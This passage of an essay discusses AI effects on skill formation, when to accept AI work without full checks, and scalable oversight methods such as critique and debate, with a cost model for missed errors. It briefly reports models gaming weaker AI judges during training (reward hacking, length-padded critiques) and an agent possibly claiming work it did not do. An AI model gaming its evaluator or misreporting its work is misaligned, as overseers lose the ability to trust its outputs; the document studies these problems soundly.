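Beginners face a different risk, sometimes called never-skilling, which is that they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with programmers learning Trio, a Python library that was new to them. There were 52 participants, half of whom could use an AI assistant, according to Engineer's Codex, a software engineering newsletter. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

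The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, because the researchers considered these the skills most needed to oversee code written by AI. The AI group fell furthest behind on debugging, which its members would need if the AI later gave them faulty code.

The study covers one library, one short task and a quiz soon afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over months of work. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of AI use, and in three of them, where people stayed mentally engaged, learning held up. But the 26 people averaged only about four per pattern, and because they chose how to use the AI, those who learned more may simply have been more curious. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software developer Goedecke questioned whether the paper proves, as many readers had assumed, that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The paper is good evidence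 that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it, but it doesn't prove a claim that general.

Some programmers report the opposite experience. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI allowed them to do, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. Developers also reported learning new skills. The survey relied on their own accounts and did not test them, and developers may take on harder work with AI without being able to judge it. The researchers warn that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and that developers have to keep closing that gap.

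### Which skills can people afford to lose?

One reply is that people have always given up skills to machines, often with little regret. Few accountants today can add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors could, and most programmers never write the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. If AI is always available during colonoscopies, and doctors with AI find more growths than doctors ever did alone, a decline in their unaided performance might be acceptable.

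The reply works when something other than the lost skill can catch the machine's mistakes. An accountant can reconcile a total with the bank statement, and a programmer can run the program. The reply works less well for colonoscopy, because a doctor who has stopped noticing growths is also less likely to notice one that the AI has missed. This fits Mollick's point that evaluating work draws on the same judgement as doing it, though the overlap is rarely complete. An editor can spot a weak novel without being able to write a good one, and someone can learn to find bugs without being quick at writing code. People's ability to check work therefore depends on whether they still practise the skills that checking requires. In Shen and Tamkin's study, AI users lagged furthest behind on those skills.

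Mollick could judge his three wizards because he had learned his trade before they existed. He asks how to train people to verify work in fields they have not mastered. This is harder for people who learn the trade with AI already available, who are in the position of Bainbridge's second generation of operators. One answer is to let them learn with AI and then test them without it. This is more limited than banning AI from all training, which would protect practice but deny students a tool that may help some of them learn faster.

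Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, gives some support for this. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Two users there can submit equally good AI-assisted work even if one used AI to practise more effectively and the other used it to avoid practising. Yao compared the users' records with those of entrants to two major international contests that forbid AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying for these contests screens out people who let AI replace their practice. Yao did not assign people to different ways of using AI, so the study cannot show that one way caused better skills. It does suggest that a test without AI can reveal a difference between users that is not visible in their finished work.

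Researchers now face a similar problem. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules for the 2027 conference, each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. The video requirement gives authors a reason to understand a proof that they could otherwise have submitted without reading. The video is a weaker test than a supervised contest because viewers cannot ask follow-up questions and an author can rehearse an explanation that AI has written.

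## When is it reasonable to accept work without a full check?

Accepting AI work without a full check is reasonable when the effort of preventing an error outweighs the harm the error is likely to cause. To judge this, users need a rough idea of how often errors get through and how much harm they do. Mollick (2025) proposes judging whether the work is useful enough for its purpose, which takes the harm into account but gives users little help in estimating how often errors get through.

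### How much would a missed error cost?

*Management as AI superpower*, which Mollick published in One Useful Thing in 2026, proposes a rule for deciding when to hand a task to AI. The rule uses the time a person would need to do the task (H), the chance that the AI's work meets that person's standard (p), and the time it takes to request the work, wait for it and evaluate it (A). Someone who tries the AI first, and redoes the task whenever it fails, spends A every time and saves H whenever the AI succeeds. The average saving is therefore pH − A. Mollick explains this in words, but the formula reproduces his example.

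Mollick takes his figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Experts needed seven hours per task on average, and checking the AI's work took them an hour. The Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time. Mollick calculates that trying the AI first would save three hours per task, which is right if prompting and waiting take about an hour more (0.72 × 7 − 2 = 3.04). By the same formula, trying the AI first on a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check saves time only if the AI succeeds more than half the time.

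The 72% is only a rough stand-in for p. It measures how often graders found the AI's work at least as good as another expert's, but work that meets that standard can still contain an error, and work that falls short can still be usable. When the test first came out, Mollick reported that AI lost mainly because it formatted work poorly and didn't follow instructions exactly. A checker can spot those faults fairly easily.

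The bigger problem is that the rule works only if the checker catches every failure. Suppose the checker misses 30% of failures, a figure invented for illustration. Then 8.4% of all tasks end in an unnoticed error. The user redoes fewer tasks, so the average saving rises to about 3.6 hours, and anyone who tracked only time would conclude that missing errors had made delegation more worthwhile. Dividing 3.6 hours by 8.4% gives about 43 hours, so delegation is worthwhile only if an unnoticed error does harm equivalent to less than about 43 hours of work.

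The same numbers show when checking is worth the trouble at all.

| What the user does | Average hours spent | Tasks ending in an unnoticed error | Cheapest option if such an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's work unchecked | 1.0 | 28% | less than about 12 hours |
| Checks for an hour and redoes the failures found | 3.4 | 8.4% | about 12 to 43 hours |
| Does the task without AI | 7.0 | 0% (assumed) | more than about 43 hours |

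The last row assumes that people working without AI make no mistakes. If the user would make an equally harmful error in 5% of tasks, the threshold for doing the work without AI rises from 43 hours to about 83. The exact thresholds matter less than how far apart they are. With the same AI and the same checker, it can be sensible to accept a class exercise unread, check an internal budget for an hour, and write a loan application without AI. The relevant harm is the average over all missed errors, so a small chance of a ruinous error can outweigh many harmless ones.

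It also matters who bears the harm if the work is wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which a business can safely automate a task only if AI costs less than the wage and checking costs less than the business is willing to spend on it. The business will spend more on checking if it would have to pay for failures, as in healthcare or finance, but less if the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear, so the work goes out unchecked. A consultant who sends a client an unverified analysis may be applying Mollick's rule correctly to their own hours, even though the client would bear the 43-hour error.

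Mollick suggests improving the odds with clearer instructions and quicker ways to evaluate the results, and says expertise in the subject helps with both. His evidence is a class in which students, mostly executives and professionals studying part-time for an MBA, had four days to build a startup with AI. Few had written code before, but they could tell when a financial model or a medical report was wrong. Someone without that background gives worse instructions and misses more errors. They also can't do the task themselves when the AI fails, as the rule requires, so they have to pay an expert or go without. The rule is therefore least useful to the users Mollick was most worried about in "On Working with Wizards".

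### What can a track record show?

People who can't judge a piece of work can still consider the system's track record. Mollick's confidence in his "wizards" came from such a record, but on work he was qualified to check. He can infer little from it about how the same systems would do on a tax question or a building survey. AI's abilities form a "jagged frontier", so success at one kind of task doesn't mean it will succeed at another.

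Mollick's sample was also very small. If a system gets three out of three tasks right, and the tasks are a fair sample, its true error rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred tasks without an error, that limit falls to about 3%. Both limits assume that the checker would have noticed every error and that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Mollick has used AI on far more than three tasks, which is some evidence, but a long run of work in which he happened to see no mistakes is much weaker evidence than a hundred checked results.

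Tests published by AI companies and researchers offer larger samples, but a headline score can overstate how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

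Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a system with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries has only about an 89% chance of getting all four right. The chance that every piece is right falls in the same way when users commission many pieces of work. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the figures are not error rates for office work. The test also didn't include agents, which may catch some of their own mistakes over a long task or make new ones. But it does show that one good answer is weak evidence that a model will handle a slightly different version of the same question.

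That suggests an easy check for people without expertise, who can make the request several times in different words and compare the results. If the results disagree, something is wrong, but agreement is less informative because a model can make the same mistake every time.

An organisation that commissions a lot of similar work can pay an expert to check a random sample in full. If the expert examines one report in twenty, chosen after the AI has finished, the organisation learns roughly how often the others are wrong without reading them. Catalini and colleagues expect such sampling to become unavoidable, because the amount of AI work can grow much faster than the number of experts. But sampling doesn't help with a single large decision, and it works slowly where results take years to appear, as in corporate strategy. By then the organisation will probably be using a different model with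 no track record.

### Can another AI do the checking?

A reader commenting on Mollick's essay about delegation objected that it treated AI as if it were still 2025. The reader argued that AI should also do the first review, since its work is now almost free. Researchers have studied versions of this idea for years as scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people evaluate AI work they couldn't reliably judge on their own.

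In the simplest method, critique, one AI produces an answer, and a second reads the task and the answer and says whether it agrees and why. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI, reads all of this and decides whether the answer is right. The hope is that checking a specific objection takes less skill than finding it. Mollick, for example, could confirm the inconsistency in his paper once GPT-5 Pro had pointed it out.

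*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the method with weaker AI models judging stronger ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. For comparison, the stronger model also argued for its own answer without a critic. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally. In those pairings, the judge became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

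In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. That looks a lot like automation bias in people. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it is plausible that users would do well to choose a critic that is better at the task than they are, ask it for specific errors, and look up each one. If the critic reports no errors, the user has nothing to look up and has to trust the critic.

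In a debate, two AI systems take opposite sides of a question, read each other's arguments over several rounds and try to persuade a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. It depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Debate should help with omissions in particular. If one system tells the bicycle maker to expand into Portugal, the opposing system can strengthen its case by mentioning the competitors that the report left out.

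Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people across five versions of the experiment. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

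People therefore learned something from hearing both sides, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time. The group that read debates also started lower, and with roughly a hundred people per group, the final difference of about nine points could be due to chance. The comparison also put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers made it defend the false statement as often as the true one, which a user's own assistant would not normally do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a 6.9% gain from debate and a 1.3% loss from a single adviser.

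Carro and colleagues also found that combining several people's verdicts, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, although only about a quarter of the judgements met that threshold. A company could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Using a weaker AI as the judge was less promising. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

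Debate may do more good during training, before any user sees the work. When a weaker AI scores a stronger one's answers, the stronger one can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to sound right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. In the debate version, a critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

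Two percentage points is a small gain. The researchers cared more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because in fields without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. But the critic needed a limit of 150 words. Without one, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because their length impressed the judge.

### What does it mean when two systems agree?

Mollick used an informal version of these methods when he had GPT-5 Pro repeat Claude's reproduction of an economics paper and found that the two results agreed.

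Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". If the checker fails on the same things as the system it checks, it misses those errors, and the work looks verified when it isn't. Suppose two systems are each wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of tasks. If they always fail on the same tasks, both will be wrong on 10%, and the second system will catch none of the first one's errors.

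Catalini and colleagues assume this overlap in their model, but other researchers have measured it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, which weakens the hope that better models can check one another. The studies disagree about whether it helps to use another company's model, as Mollick did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one.

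A second system can still catch some mistakes as long as its errors sometimes differ from the first's, and when the two disagree, the user knows where to look. But their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent checks would be.

Mollick's case was also stronger than two models agreeing on an opinion. Both had to reproduce numbers that human researchers had already published, and a botched analysis is unlikely to produce the right table by chance. An agent could still report a match without having done all the work, but rerunning its code would expose this. Neither model could determine from the files whether the researchers had collected their data properly. A reader commented on the essay that a true replication means running the experiments again, a distinction Mollick had acknowledged in a footnote. His check gave good reason to believe that the paper's numbers followed from its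 data, but much weaker reason to believe its conclusions.

### The conjurer in *Co-Existence*

In *Co-Existence*, published in October 2026, Mollick treats delegation as one of three ways to work with AI. Arnold (2026), a reader of the book, describes all three in *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*. The centaur, who divides the work with the AI, and the cyborg, who passes it back and forth, match the two methods Mollick described in 2024. The conjurer delegates a substantial task and evaluates the result. The name makes the user the magician, a role that "On Working with Wizards" gave to the AI.

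Arnold, who works in education, sorted her uses of AI into the three groups. As a conjurer, she has AI turn dictated thoughts into emails, summarise the week's circulars and update a routine annual paper. She does the first reading of interview data herself because she needs to know the material. Most of her delegated tasks fit the rule about stakes, since a clumsy sentence in an email does little harm and she will see it before sending. A riskier task is tracking students through admissions, where an agent identifies who needs a letter and she acts on the cases it flags. If it overlooks a student, she sees no sign of the error, and the student suffers the consequences.

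Arnold had an AI search tool, Perplexity, draft the post's list of examples. It sometimes confused Mollick's terms, and she was able to correct it because she had read the book.

Mollick also varied how much he left to AI when working on his book, according to his announcement of it in One Useful Thing, *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*. He drafted every chapter himself. A "council of AI models" checked his facts, but he also read every paper he cited. For the book's website, he gave Claude Code the text, the cover and a few instructions, then asked for changes. He left even more to AI for a page aimed at AI systems that might recommend the book. OpenAI's Codex showed versions to dozens of models, ran the comparisons and produced the final draft. Mollick could correct a mistake on that page in minutes, unlike one in the printed book.
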